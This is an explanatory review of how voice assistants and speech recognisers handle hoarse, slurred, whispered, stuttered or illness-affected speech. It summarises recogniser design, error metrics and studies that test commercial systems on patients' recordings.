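# Speech recognition for voices changed by illness or medication and for emphatic or atypical speech

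## How a voice assistant hears a command, and what changes in a voice

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, or a recogniser for short, turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant depend on it, as do dictation tools and the voice controls in cars. Developers train a recogniser on recordings paired with transcripts, and most of the people recorded have no speech disorder and talk at an ordinary pace and volume.

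Recognisers make more errors on atypical speech, meaning speech whose sound or timing differs markedly from most of the training data. A cold can make a voice hoarse for a week, a stroke can slur speech, and Parkinson's disease can leave a voice faint for years, with better and worse hours depending on when the person last took medication. Healthy people also produce atypical speech when they shout, or when they over-pronounce a command that a device has just misheard. The errors matter most to people with few other ways to operate a device. *PB-LRDWWS System for the SLT 2024 Low-Resource Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting Challenge* (2024) points out that the neurological disorders that impair speech often cause paralysis too, which makes keyboards and touch screens hard to use.

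### From wake word to sound features

*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an Apple study of people who stutter, describes the usual sequence. The user first says a wake word, a fixed phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri" that opens the interaction, and then a command such as "turn off the bedroom light". The recogniser transcribes the words as they arrive while another model, the endpointer, estimates whether the user has finished. A language-understanding model then works out the user's intent from the transcript, and a final component switches off the light, asks a follow-up question or reports that it could not understand.

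Devices use a small wake-word detector before the recogniser because running the recogniser continuously would use more power and cause more false alarms. According to Apple, Siri's detector runs a small neural network on a low-power chip. For each short slice of sound, the network computes probabilities for 23 states: three for each of seven phonemes (speech sounds) in the trigger phrases, one for silence and one for background. A further step combines these probabilities across slices into a single score. If the score is high enough, a larger model on the main processor re-scores the same audio, and on a personal device such as a phone, another model checks whether the voice belongs to the owner.

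A slurred "s" or "r" lowers the phoneme probabilities, and a very quiet voice may score closer to background. The ownership check can also fail if the owner's voice has changed since they set up the phone. In the version Apple described in 2018, the phone turned five enrolment phrases into vectors, lists of numbers that summarise a voice. It compared each new "Hey Siri" with every stored vector and woke only if the average similarity passed a threshold. Raising the threshold kept out more strangers but produced more false rejects, where the owner says the phrase and nothing happens. Apple's engineers wanted vectors that would stay stable across a "groggy morning voice", a normal voice and a raised one. The phone also added newly accepted phrases to the profile, up to 40 in all, so the profile could follow a gradual change. This would help less with a sudden change, such as laryngitis, because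 rejected phrases never entered the profile.

There is a further filter after the wake word. Apple's system examines the whole utterance for signs that the device woke by mistake, and one such sign is a large number of competing transcripts, since background noise tends to produce many and a clear request few. Slurred speech could plausibly produce many as well. Neither of Apple's accounts reports separate results for disordered voices, so these weaknesses are inferences from the design. Researchers have nonetheless taken the problem seriously enough to hold a contest on it. *Optimizing Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting* (2024) describes an entry to a challenge in which teams built detectors for individual Mandarin speakers with dysarthria, using only a small number of each person's own recordings. (Dysarthria is slurred, weak or poorly timed speech caused by impaired nerve control of the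 speech muscles.)

Endpointing is the assistant's decision that the user has finished speaking. According to Amazon's *Alexa unveils new speech recognition, text-to-speech technologies*, which covers the generation of Alexa before Alexa+, the earliest endpointers relied entirely on the length of a pause. Later recognisers learned to output an end-of-speech marker along with the words. Alexa then gained a second model that weighs the transcript so far against acoustic cues, so a pause after "turn off the" doesn't necessarily count as the end of the command.

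An endpointer that waits longer interrupts fewer speakers but responds more slowly. For each slice of sound, Apple's model computes the likelihood that the utterance is complete, and it stops listening once that likelihood passes a threshold. Lea and colleagues started from a setting at which 97 per cent of utterances from the general population came through whole. People who stutter often have blocks, moments when they are trying to speak and little or no sound comes out, and speakers who blocked more often tended to be cut off more often (a rank correlation of 0.64). Long pauses from any other cause produce much the same signal. A slow start is also a risk. *Too Slow to Be Useful?* (2022) reports that in a trial of the Amazon Echo, if a user did not begin talking in time, the device either tried to transcribe background noise or closed the session.

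The recogniser works on numbers computed from the sound. Alexa's used 30-millisecond frames, each a snapshot of the signal's frequency spectrum. Log-mel features, a common choice, record the energy in each of several dozen frequency bands on a logarithmic scale, with the bands spaced roughly as in human hearing. Some newer systems, such as *Omnilingual ASR*, a 2025 family of recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, skip this step and feed the waveform directly to a neural network. In either case, a faint voice has little energy above the noise of the room, and a breathy one adds hiss across the spectrum. Later stages can only infer from context any speech that the noise has masked.

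### Three designs of recogniser

A modern recogniser has an encoder, a neural network that turns the frames into a shorter sequence of more abstract vectors, and a way to turn those vectors into text. Aligning the speech with the text is difficult because the training transcripts do not show which frames belong to which letter. Two seconds of speech make about 67 frames of 30 milliseconds, for example, while "turn off the bedroom light" has 22 letters. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) lists three designs as the most popular, and they differ mainly in how they handle alignment.

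Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gives every frame either a label, such as a letter, or a "blank". Merging repeated labels and then deleting the blanks produces the text, so the sequence o, o, blank, f, blank, f, f becomes "off". Many labellings collapse to the same text, and the model adds up their probabilities:

P(C | X) = Σ_A Π_t P(a_t | X)

Here X is the audio, C is the transcript, A ranges over all the labellings that collapse to C, and a_t is the label at frame t. Using a product makes the strong assumption that, given the audio, the label at each frame is independent of the labels at the others. CTC therefore has no explicit model of which words tend to follow which, although a powerful encoder can learn some of this.

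The transducer relaxes the assumption. It adds a prediction network that summarises the text output so far, and it uses that summary and the current frame to choose the next label. It can output several labels at one frame, or none, and it moves to the next frame when it outputs a blank. CTC and transducer models both suit an assistant because they can transcribe while the person is still talking, provided that the encoder does not need to look far ahead.

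An attention-based encoder-decoder normally processes the whole recording before it outputs anything. For each new piece of text, the decoder computes a weight for every encoded frame, sums the weighted frames, and combines the result with the text already produced. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, has this design. The decoder can draw on context from the entire utterance, but nothing forces it to move steadily through the audio. *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, a survey by Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), cites experiments in which attention models did very badly on long or noisy utterances for this reason. Such models can also "hallucinate", producing fluent text with little basis in the recording.

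All these designs remain in use, and they can share components. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) uses the same type of speech encoder with both a CTC output layer and a decoder of the kind found in large language models. For atypical voices, the encoder may matter more than the choice among the three designs. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that developers have replaced a transducer's prediction network with a simple lookup table, and conclude that most of a recogniser's power lies in its encoder.

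### Why unfamiliar sounds become wrong words

Every recogniser searches for the most probable transcript of the audio. At each step, it divides a total probability of one among a fixed set of labels, so even a sound unlike anything in its training data is scored only against labels for familiar sounds. Unless the developer adds a confidence check, the recogniser then outputs an ordinary-looking word.

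The words "off" and "on" show how little it can take. In many accents their vowels are nearly the same, and the final consonant carries the difference. If a speaker's "f" is too faint to stand out from the noise, the audio supports both words about equally, and whichever phrase was more common in the training text tends to win. Some systems make this influence explicit by adding a term from a separate language model to the score of each candidate:

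score(C) = log P(C | X) + γ log P_LM(C)

A larger γ gives more weight to what people usually say. This helps recognition when a person with unclear speech makes a common request, but hurts it when the request contains an unusual name.

The same process can produce extra words when a speaker stutters. Lea and colleagues found that 80.9 per cent of the Apple recogniser's errors on speakers with moderate or severe stutters were insertions. The recogniser had often turned a repeated syllable into a separate word, so "vocabulary", spoken with repetitions, could come out as "vocab cab Cavaleri".

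Part of the trouble is a shortage of recordings of atypical speech. Whisper's developers trained it on 680,000 hours of audio. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, report that between 2008 and 2023 the largest public English collection of dysarthric speech suitable for training and testing held 22 hours from 16 speakers. Over the same period, the best error rates fell by a factor of five for people without dysarthria and by a factor of three for people with it. The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, collects and shares recordings of people with speech disabilities to narrow that gap.

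More data should help most where a speaker makes the right distinctions in an unfamiliar way, for instance by producing every "s" as something closer to "sh" while keeping it distinct from other sounds. Where two sounds have merged completely, a recognizer can tell them apart only from context. Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, found that language models that accept audio directly had no advantage on severe dysarthria under default settings, although the amount of text they have seen might be expected to help them use context. Some of the models also switched to other languages.

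### From transcript to action

A voice assistant can still act correctly when the recogniser gets a word wrong. If the recogniser outputs "turn off the bedroom like", the language-understanding model still has the verb and the room, and may well choose the right light. Recognition errors therefore tend to do less harm in an assistant than in dictation, where the text is the product. Amazon added two other safeguards to the older Alexa. A large language model reranked the recogniser's candidate transcripts, and a second model tried to infer the missing end of a truncated command or prompted a clarifying question.

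Context helps much less when the error produces another sensible command. "Turn on the bedroom light" is a reasonable request, so the assistant has no basis for questioning it unless it takes into account whether the light is already on.

The newest assistants integrate these stages more closely. Amazon built Alexa+ around several large language models connected to services and devices. VentureBeat reports that Amazon's Nova Sonic model combines recognition, language processing and speech synthesis, which previously used separate models, and that Alexa+ uses Nova Sonic's speech encoder. Apple says its most powerful on-device model, which handles more than text, makes dictation more accurate. A combined model may make better use of context, but its encoder must still have been trained on voices like the user's.

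### What changes in a voice

Speech begins when air from the lungs passes between the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx. They open and close rapidly, breaking the flow into pulses. The rate of the pulses sets the pitch; among 200 Siri users in one of Apple's tests, average pitch ranged from 75 to 250 pulses per second. The throat, mouth and nose then shape the sound. The tongue, lips and jaw form vowels and consonants, and the soft palate, a flap at the back of the mouth, opens or closes the passage to the nose. Timing matters throughout, since a difference of a few hundredths of a second in when the vocal folds start vibrating can separate "b" from "p".

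When breath support is weak, the voice is quiet and often fades towards the end of a phrase. The final consonants are lost first, and the fading can trigger the endpointer before the speaker has finished. Turning up the microphone amplifies the room noise as well. Low volume is typical of Parkinson's disease but seldom occurs alone. Zheng and colleagues describe the usual pattern as constant low energy, flat pitch, reduced movement of the articulators and a breathy or even whispered voice.

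Dysphonia is a hoarse, breathy or strained voice caused by problems with the vocal folds or their control. Laryngitis, growths on the folds, overuse and nerve damage can all cause it. The folds may close incompletely, which lets air hiss through, or vibrate unevenly. Clinicians often measure the unevenness on a held vowel, using jitter and shimmer. Jitter is the variation in the length of successive vibration cycles, commonly calculated as the average difference between neighbouring cycles divided by the average cycle length. Cycles of 8.0, 8.2 and 7.9 milliseconds differ by 0.2 and then 0.3, an average of 0.25, which gives a jitter of about 3 per cent. A healthy voice on a steady vowel usually stays around 1 per cent or below. Shimmer is the same calculation applied to the peak amplitude of each cycle, so it measures unevenness in loudness. Neither measure means much for a whisper, because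 the folds do not vibrate regularly. In a recogniser's input, the irregularity normally appears as a blurred spectrum rather than as separate jitter and shimmer values, because a 30-millisecond frame spans nearly four of the cycles in this example.

Dysarthria mainly disturbs the movements of the tongue, lips, jaw and soft palate, but it can also affect breathing and the vocal folds. Its causes include cerebral palsy, stroke, Parkinson's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. Alsayegh and Masood list its effects on speech as imprecise consonants, distorted vowels, too much nasal sound, variable speed and abnormal prosody (pitch, loudness, timing and stress). They also distinguish several types, including spastic (stiff muscles), flaccid (weak muscles) and ataxic (poor coordination), which distort the sound in different ways.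 A recogniser that works well on one type may do badly on another.

Changes in airflow through the nose can cause errors. A cold blocks the nose, so "m" and "n" lose their resonance and sound more like "b" and "d", and "my" begins to sound like "by". If a weak soft palate fails to close, air escapes through the nose during sounds that should come only through the mouth, and "b" sounds more like "m".

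Timing can change even when each individual sound is clear. Stuttering adds repetitions, prolonged sounds and blocks. Stroke can cause aphasia, an impairment of language itself, and both aphasia and dementia can cause long pauses while the speaker searches for a word. Slow but continuous speech is less of a problem for a CTC model, which can give the same label to many frames in a row, than silence in the middle of a command, when the endpointer may close the microphone before the speaker finishes. A diagnosis alone does not predict how a person's timing will change. Most of the recordings in the Speech Accessibility Project challenge came from people with Parkinson's disease, yet the set also included seven speakers with very long runs of stuttering and others whose speech was extremely fast or slow.

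Unlike the other changes, emphasis is at least partly under the speaker's control. People raise their voices in a noisy car, stress the word a device got wrong, or hyperarticulate, which means speaking over-carefully, usually slower and louder, with exaggerated sounds and added pauses. This can help a human listener, but it may move the speech further from the recogniser's training data, and the added pauses can again trigger endpointing before the speaker has finished.

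### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words actually said. A lower WER is better. If the user says "turn off the bedroom light" and the recogniser outputs "turn on the bedroom light", one word in five is wrong, so the WER is 20 per cent, and the command is reversed. If the output were "turn off the bedroom lights", the WER would also be 20 per cent, but the light would probably still go off as the user wanted. Some researchers therefore also score how much of the meaning is preserved.

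The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. Changing "off" to "on" takes one substitution and one deletion, and the command has 26 characters including spaces, so the CER is 2/26, or about 8 per cent. CER penalises a nearly correct word less than a completely wrong one, and it suits languages such as Mandarin, which is written without spaces between words.

Scoring choices can change the result. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100 per cent, so the organisers of the 2025 challenge capped it at 100 per cent for each utterance. They also scored each output against two transcripts, one with the speaker's repetitions and self-corrections and one without, and kept the better result. Lea and colleagues counted errors against the words the speaker intended. A few speakers with very high error rates can also raise the mean for a group in which most people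 do fairly well. As a rough guide, Lea and colleagues cite suggestions that an assistant needs a WER below 10 or 15 per cent to be usable, depending on the task.

WER also leaves out failures that happen before transcription. Researchers usually calculate it on complete recordings, so it does not count wake words that the device missed or commands that it cut off halfway. Measuring those failures requires the false-reject rate for wake words and the truncation rate for endpointing.

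## Tests of commercial recognisers on patients' recordings

Most tests of commercial recognisers on disordered voices use complete recordings, often from a clinic's archive. Researchers take recordings of patients reading a set text, play them to a phone or smart speaker or upload them to a transcription service, and compare the output with the text. Many tests also include people without a disorder. *Investigating the Accessibility of Voice Assistants With Impaired Users* (2020) describes an early example, in which Ballati and colleagues tested three off-the-shelf voice assistants on sentences from TORGO, a public database that includes eight English speakers with dysarthria.

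Every product receives the same audio, so the products can be compared fairly, and a comparison group shows how much of the error is associated with the disorder. These tests are less informative about how well a person would manage at home, where a user can rephrase a command or move closer to the microphone. Recognisers also perform differently on reading aloud and on conversation. Tobin, Nelson and colleagues (2024) investigated why, using recordings of 27 people, in *Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Speech in Individuals With Disordered Speech*.

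Many of these studies report the percentage of words the recogniser got right, not the WER. That percentage doesn't account for inserted words, so an accuracy of 70 per cent means a WER of at least 30 per cent.

### Hoarse and strained voices

Rohlfing, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Siri*, tested Google Voice and the dictation programs on two iPhones, the 6S and the 11 Pro. They played each program recordings of 30 people with voice disorders and 23 without, all reading the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in speech clinics. The iPhone 6S got 68.6 per cent of the patients' words right and 91.9 per cent of the comparison group's. The figures were 71.2 and 93.7 per cent for the iPhone 11 Pro, and 68.7 and 93.8 per cent for Google Voice.

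Errors rose with the severity of the dysphonia. Clinicians' ratings of severity accounted for 61 to 67 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the program, and the link held after the researchers controlled for diagnosis, age, gender, pitch and speaking rate. The test may understate the problem for people with weak voices, because Rohlfing and colleagues played every recording at the same loudness and distance, whereas a faint voice across a kitchen would reach the microphone more quietly.

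Human listeners would probably have coped better with these recordings. *Speech Intelligibility in Speakers With Adductor Laryngeal Dystonia* (Duque, Vojtech and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people usually understand dysphonic speakers well in a quiet room but have difficulty when there is background noise. The study itself concerned adductor laryngeal dystonia, also known as spasmodic dysphonia, a neurological disorder in which spasms press the vocal folds together and interrupt the voice. Five listeners transcribed sentences from 44 patients and 44 matched controls, with a babble of other voices almost as loud as the speaker. They got 70.5 per cent of the patients' words right and 84.9 per cent of the controls'. The phone programs did about as badly on dysphonic voices without added babble as these listeners did with it, although the speakers and texts were different.

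Later tests produced higher scores. In *Quantifying and Improving the Performance of Speech Recognition Systems on Dysphonic Speech*, Hidalgo Lopez, Sandeep and colleagues (2023) measured accuracies of 84.55 per cent for IBM Watson, 88.57 per cent for Amazon Transcribe and 93.56 per cent for Microsoft Azure. All three did well on normal voices, but IBM Watson and Amazon Transcribe did significantly worse on dysphonic ones, mainly because of patients with spasmodic dysphonia or a paralysed vocal fold.

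The same researchers then trained a custom version of the Microsoft recogniser on recordings of patients with those two conditions. It reached 96.43 per cent on dysphonic voices and 97.62 per cent on normal ones. Hidalgo Lopez and colleagues suspect that the original products had too few dysphonic voices in their training data. The result fits that explanation but does not prove it, because a custom model can also improve by learning the sentences that clinic patients typically read.

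Dumican, Tucker and Thijs (2026) report the highest figures in *Transcription Accuracy of Two Speech-to-Text Programs in Dysphonic Voices*, a Voice Foundation conference abstract. They uploaded clinic recordings of six short sentences, 36 words in all, to two Microsoft products. Accuracy averaged 98 per cent in Word and 92 per cent in Azure. The lowest scores were 64 per cent in Word and 28 per cent in Azure, or about 23 and 10 of the 36 words.

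Recognisers have very likely improved, but the difference between 69 per cent in 2021 and 98 per cent in 2026 does not show by how much, because the studies used different methods. Rohlfing and colleagues played a longer passage aloud to a device, whereas Dumican and colleagues uploaded files. The 2026 study left out patients with further conditions, such as stroke, that affected their articulation. It also scored the programs leniently, not counting hesitations, mispronunciations or sentences that the patient had read incorrectly against them. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether Azure's 92 per cent reflects the patients' voices or the difficulty of the task. Comparing scores by year can also mislead, as Azure's was slightly higher in 2023 than in 2026.

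The choice of text may also inflate the newer scores. Clinicians' standard passages and sentences are widely available online, and a recogniser that has learned them can fill in words that are unclear in the recording. Measuring progress properly would require running the 2021 recordings through today's products, ideally along with new sentences from the same patients.

Orbelo, Renkert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Handicapping Impact of Voice Disorders on Human and Automated Communications*, surveyed 56 patients with voice disorders and 32 people with healthy voices. The patients reported more trouble with automated voice systems, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used them.

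### Slurred speech

Dictation software much older than today's could handle some dysarthric speakers if the vocabulary was small. *Estimation of Phoneme-Specific HMM Topologies for the Automatic Recognition of Dysarthric Speech* (2013) cites tests of commercial programs with vocabularies of fewer than 50 words, in which recognition ranged from 50 to 95 per cent. A later study by Gutz and colleagues found that recognition fell steeply with severity. The 2025 review *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* gives the study's recognition rates as 82 per cent for speakers of normal intelligibility, 77 per cent for mild impairment, 49 per cent for moderate, 24 per cent for severe and 3.9 per cent for profound.

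In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services: four conventional recognisers and four multimodal large language models, which accept audio as well as text. They uploaded 732 TORGO recordings from eight people with dysarthria (two mild, two moderate and four severe). They used each service as supplied, without adapting it to the speakers. The table gives the mean WER in per cent, with the conventional recognisers first.

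| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 64.0 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1 | 23.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4 | 25.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |

For the two mildly affected speakers, most of the services were about as accurate as they are on typical speech. For moderate dysarthria, even the best service's WER was above the rough usability limit of 10 or 15 per cent. Results on mild dysarthria were a poor predictor of results on more serious cases. GPT-4o had the lowest WER on mild dysarthria, but its WER on severe dysarthria was more than seven points higher than those of AssemblyAI and Whisper. Deepgram's medical version was no better overall than its standard one, perhaps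 because its developers had tuned it for medical vocabulary rather than patients' voices.

Most errors on severe dysarthria were substitutions. GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost". That sentence is fluent, so a reader would have little reason to suspect a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes got stuck repeating itself and once produced about 4,000 words for an eight-word sentence. Alsayegh and Masood therefore capped each recording's WER at 100 per cent.

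Multimodal models also accept written instructions, and the researchers tried three versions. The shortest asked only for a verbatim transcript of the English speech. On severe dysarthria, the instructions lowered GPT-4o's WER from 60.1 per cent to between 52.9 and 54.5, and GPT-4o Mini's from 66.0 to about 55. The wording made little difference. Without instructions, the two models answered in another language on 38 and 54 of the 284 severe recordings. For example, "Usually minus several buttons" became something resembling Welsh. With instructions, this happened on at most 11 recordings.

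The instructions therefore seem to have corrected the choice of language more than the recognition of sounds. Google's models rarely changed language even without them, and the instructions did not consistently improve their results on severe dysarthria. On moderate dysarthria, the longest instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER from 22.5 to 27.1 per cent, but on mild dysarthria, Gemini 2.5 Flash's WER fell from 7.6 to about 3.6 per cent.

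TORGO limits what can be concluded about voice assistants from these results. The speakers wore a head-mounted microphone in a laboratory, a setup that picks up a quiet voice better than a device on a shelf does. Alsayegh and Masood also left out every recording of fewer than three words, which removed commands such as "stop". There were only eight speakers, and some developers may have trained on TORGO, which has been public for over a decade. The Speech Accessibility Project has a much larger collection, but the approval process for access was too slow for this study. The table dates from September 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer speech models.

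### Speech after removal of the larynx

Surgeons sometimes remove the whole larynx to treat cancer, an operation called total laryngectomy. The patient keeps the tongue, lips and jaw but loses the vocal folds, and needs another source of sound. *Advancing Electrolaryngeal Speech Enhancement Through Speech-Text Representation Learning* (2026) describes three options:

- In oesophageal speech, the person uses air in the oesophagus (the gullet). It takes months to learn, not everyone succeeds, and the limited air supply allows only short, broken phrases.
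- Tracheoesophageal speech requires a surgical opening between the windpipe and the oesophagus. As ASHA's *Communication After Total Laryngectomy* explains, the person covers the breathing hole in the neck, and air from the lungs passes through a one-way valve and vibrates the tissue above it. This gives more fluent speech but needs continuing medical care.
- An electrolarynx is a handheld device that vibrates against the neck. Many patients can use one within days of surgery, though they often speak more slowly to make themselves understood.

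All three could cause trouble for a recogniser trained on ordinary voices. An electrolarynx, for instance, tends to keep buzzing through a "p", which makes the sound harder to tell from a "b".

Direct tests are scarce. *Automatic speech recognition in voice-speech rehabilitation effectiveness evaluation in patients after laryngectomy* compared speech-recognition software with one trained and one untrained listener. The patients were three groups of 30 people without a larynx, each group using a different way of speaking, and 14 people who had had other operations on the larynx. The software recognised the least speech. Both it and the untrained listener did worse on patients without a larynx than on those who had kept it, while the trained listener understood every type of speech well. The researchers attribute the gap between the software and the listeners to the listeners' ability to use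 meaning and context. Their summary gives no accuracy figures, and their software was an assessment tool, so the error rates of today's assistants on these voices are still unknown.

Some researchers have avoided sound altogether. In *Silent Speech Recognition as an Alternative Communication Device for Persons With Laryngectomy*, eight people read phrases from a 2,500-word vocabulary while sensors on the face and neck recorded their muscle activity. The average WER was 10.3 per cent with eight sensors, but the models were trained on phrases from the participants, whereas an off-the-shelf product would not be. A lip-reading app needs only a phone, but its results so far are weaker. In *Utility of a Novel Mobile Lip‐Reading Application for Patients After Total Laryngectomy*, Fassler, Krishnapura and colleagues (2026) gave such an app to 16 patients in hospital, and it returned the right phrase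 at the first attempt 43 per cent of the time.

### Whispered speech

Severe laryngitis can leave a person able only to whisper. *Improving Whispered Speech Recognition Performance using Pseudo-whispered based Data Augmentation* (2023) identifies the missing vibration of the vocal folds as the main reason recognisers fail on whispers. The effect on a particular product can still be small. In *Leveraging Self-Supervised Models for Automatic Whispered Speech Recognition* (2024), a version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser had a word error rate of 16.7 per cent on normal speech and 18.8 per cent on whispered speech.

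*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, covers eleven recognisers tested in October and November 2026. The researchers, who work at a dictation company, streamed studio recordings of 107 people who had read the Rainbow Passage twice, once normally and once in a whisper. On normal speech, every system had a WER of 2.5 per cent or less. Whispering added less than one percentage point for the systems from Meta, Google and ElevenLabs and for both of OpenAI's hosted services. It added about 7 points for two AssemblyAI models, 10 for a copy of Whisper that the researchers ran themselves, 24 for Zoom and 31 for Qwen3-ASR, an open model.

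Nearly all the additional errors were missing words. In some cases the recogniser never received the audio because a voice activity detector, a small model that detects speech, had discarded the whisper as silence. The researchers' installation of Qwen had such a detector, and less strict settings reduced the missing words from 32 to 6 per cent on a smaller set of whispered messages from one speaker. On the 107 whispering speakers, a copy of Whisper with a detector had a WER of 42.9 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for a copy without one. Changing the equivalent settings at AssemblyAI and Zoom recovered only a small share of the missing words.

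These results come from a general speech collection, not from patients. Someone who has to whisper because of illness may also be short of breath or partly hoarse, and would be speaking spontaneously instead of reading a famous passage. Comparing normal and whispered readings of the same text by the same people still isolates the effect of the voice far better than the dysphonia studies do. Specialised training can reduce the remaining errors. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a model built for whispered speech, reached a CER of 1.31 per cent on whispered Mandarin and 0.63 per cent on normal speech.

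### Averages and individual speakers

An average accuracy of 92 per cent, such as Azure's in the 2026 dysphonia study, could come from thirty patients who all score 92 and can all use the product. The average would be the same if 27 of them scored 98 and three scored 38, but the product would then be useless to those three.

In the available data, errors seem to be spread unevenly across speakers. One of the AssemblyAI models had an average WER of 8.1 per cent on the whispering speakers, but its WER was 20 per cent or more for 17 of the 107. Human listeners' results were also uneven. In the experiment by Duque and colleagues, listeners understood fewer than half of the words spoken by seven of the 44 patients, but at least 61 per cent of every control speaker's words. Severity ratings did not reliably identify the seven patients. Listeners understood 3 per cent of the words of a man whose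 dysphonia clinicians had rated 45 out of 100, and 92 per cent of the words of a woman rated 74.

Dysarthria severity labels are a similarly rough guide to accuracy. AssemblyAI's average WER was 36 per cent for one man in the severe group and 65 per cent for another. Results also varied from sentence to sentence. Across the eight services, about 10 per cent of the severe recordings were transcribed perfectly, and 28 per cent had a WER of 100 per cent or more. For a user in this group, the same device would sometimes work and sometimes fail completely.

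The speakers a recogniser transcribes poorly may not be the ones people struggle to understand. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* (2026) reports a small pilot in which Whisper did better than most lay listeners on one patient with dysarthria, but worse than all of them on another patient's sentences. The listeners were not native English speakers, which may have lowered their scores. A family's impression that someone is easy to understand is therefore weak evidence that a device will recognise that person's speech, and trying the device for a few minutes would tell them more.

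Switching products helps some of these people much more than others. In the whispering test, five of the systems had a WER below 20 per cent for every speaker, so a person whom Zoom or Qwen transcribed badly had several good alternatives. For the most severely affected man in TORGO, the best of the eight services still had a WER of 65 per cent.

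## The same speaker on different days: colds, medication and treatment

A few minutes' trial of a device shows how well it works that day. A week later the same person may have a cold, and someone with Parkinson's disease may sound different an hour after a pill than just before it. Tonkin and Tourte's *Assessing privacy-friendly local open-source voice annotation for participants with Parkinson's disease* describes a home assistant that logs an entry when the user says "I'm taking my medication". People would often say this as the previous dose wears off, which may be when a recogniser has most trouble with their speech.

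### Why researchers record the same person twice

A comparison between ill and healthy people mixes the effect of the illness with every other difference between the two groups. In *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* (2025), Google's Chirp 2 recogniser had a WER of 23.2 per cent on people with Parkinson's disease describing a picture, and 14.5 per cent on healthy people. But some speakers used Canadian French and others English, and the WER was 25.7 per cent in French and 9.7 per cent in English. If the patient group included more French speakers, language could explain part of the gap.

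Recording the same person in both states avoids this. A simple model of the error rate shows why:

WER(person, state) = a_person + b_state + noise

Here a is the person's usual error rate, and b is the effect of being ill or off medication. Subtracting one of a person's results from the other removes a.

Recording the same people both ill and healthy also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose people's usual error rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each person's results vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 5. With 20 ill and 20 healthy people, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2 × (15² + 5²) / 20), or 5 points. With 20 people recorded in both states, it is √(2 × 5² / 20), or about 1.6 points. An illness that added 5 points to the WER could easily be missed in the first study but would probably be detected in the second.

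In a before-and-after comparison, people may read a passage better the second time, or worse because they are tired, and either change would look like an effect of the illness or the drug. A comparison group recorded at the same intervals helps to separate these effects. Hernández-García, Guerrero-López and colleagues (2024), in *A voice and speech corpus of patients who underwent upper airway surgery*, recorded 81 Spanish speakers who had operations on the nose, sinuses or tonsils, along with 26 people who had minor surgery unrelated to the voice. They recorded each person about a week before surgery, two weeks after it and again after nearly three months.

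Before sinus surgery, 13.5 per cent of the sound energy on a held vowel came through the nose, and two weeks afterwards the figure was 20.8 per cent, a rise of about 7 points. In the comparison group it fell from 16.3 to 14.6 per cent over the same period, so the change relative to that group was about 9 points. By the third session this difference had shrunk to about 4 points. Individual scores varied widely, so these averages are only approximate, but they suggest that the result of such a study can depend heavily on when the second recording takes place.

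Repeated recordings can also track a lasting decline. Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues (2022) followed four people with ALS because a personal model (a recogniser adapted to one speaker) may go out of date as that speaker's voice changes.

### Colds

A German collection made for a 2017 research competition contains about 45 hours of speech from 630 people. About a third of them had a "severe" cold at the time, according to Huckvale and Beke (2017) in *It Sounds Like You Have a Cold!* Wagner, Fraga-Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Infected Phonemes*, used the collection to find out which sounds a cold changes. The people with colds had lower-pitched vowels, probably because swollen vocal folds vibrate more slowly. Their stops (such as "p" and "d") and liquids ("l" and "r") contained more noise. Most fricatives, such as "s" and "f", had a different timbre.

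Wagner and colleagues then trained a separate cold detector for each speech sound. They scored each one by averaging the percentage of cold samples and the percentage of healthy samples that it labelled correctly, so guessing would score 50. Consonants as a group scored 62.7 and vowels 60.8. The researchers conclude that a cold affects consonants more, and suggest this is because the mouth already obstructs the air during a consonant, so a little extra swelling has an audible effect. But the difference is under two points, and the best single sound was a vowel, the weak "uh" at the end of German words such as "bitte", which scored 65.2.

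The sounds "m" and "n" scored only 59.6, although a blocked nose should affect them most. Wagner and colleagues think few speakers had a completely blocked nose, and they often found it hard to tell by ear who had a cold. A cold severe enough to make "my" sound like "by" may therefore be uncommon.

*The Influence of Common Colds and Its Interaction with Lexical Tones*, a 2023 conference paper by Mou and Zhu, compared 45 Mandarin speakers who had colds with 47 who did not. In the voices of people with colds, the regular vibration of the vocal folds stood out less clearly from the noise, and jitter was 0.22 percentage points higher. Shimmer did not differ significantly. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, and the effect of a cold depended on the tone. Jitter was 0.42 points higher on the falling-rising tone and 0.35 points higher on the falling tone, but no higher on the level tone. Mou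 and Zhu attribute this to the extra effort needed to change pitch.

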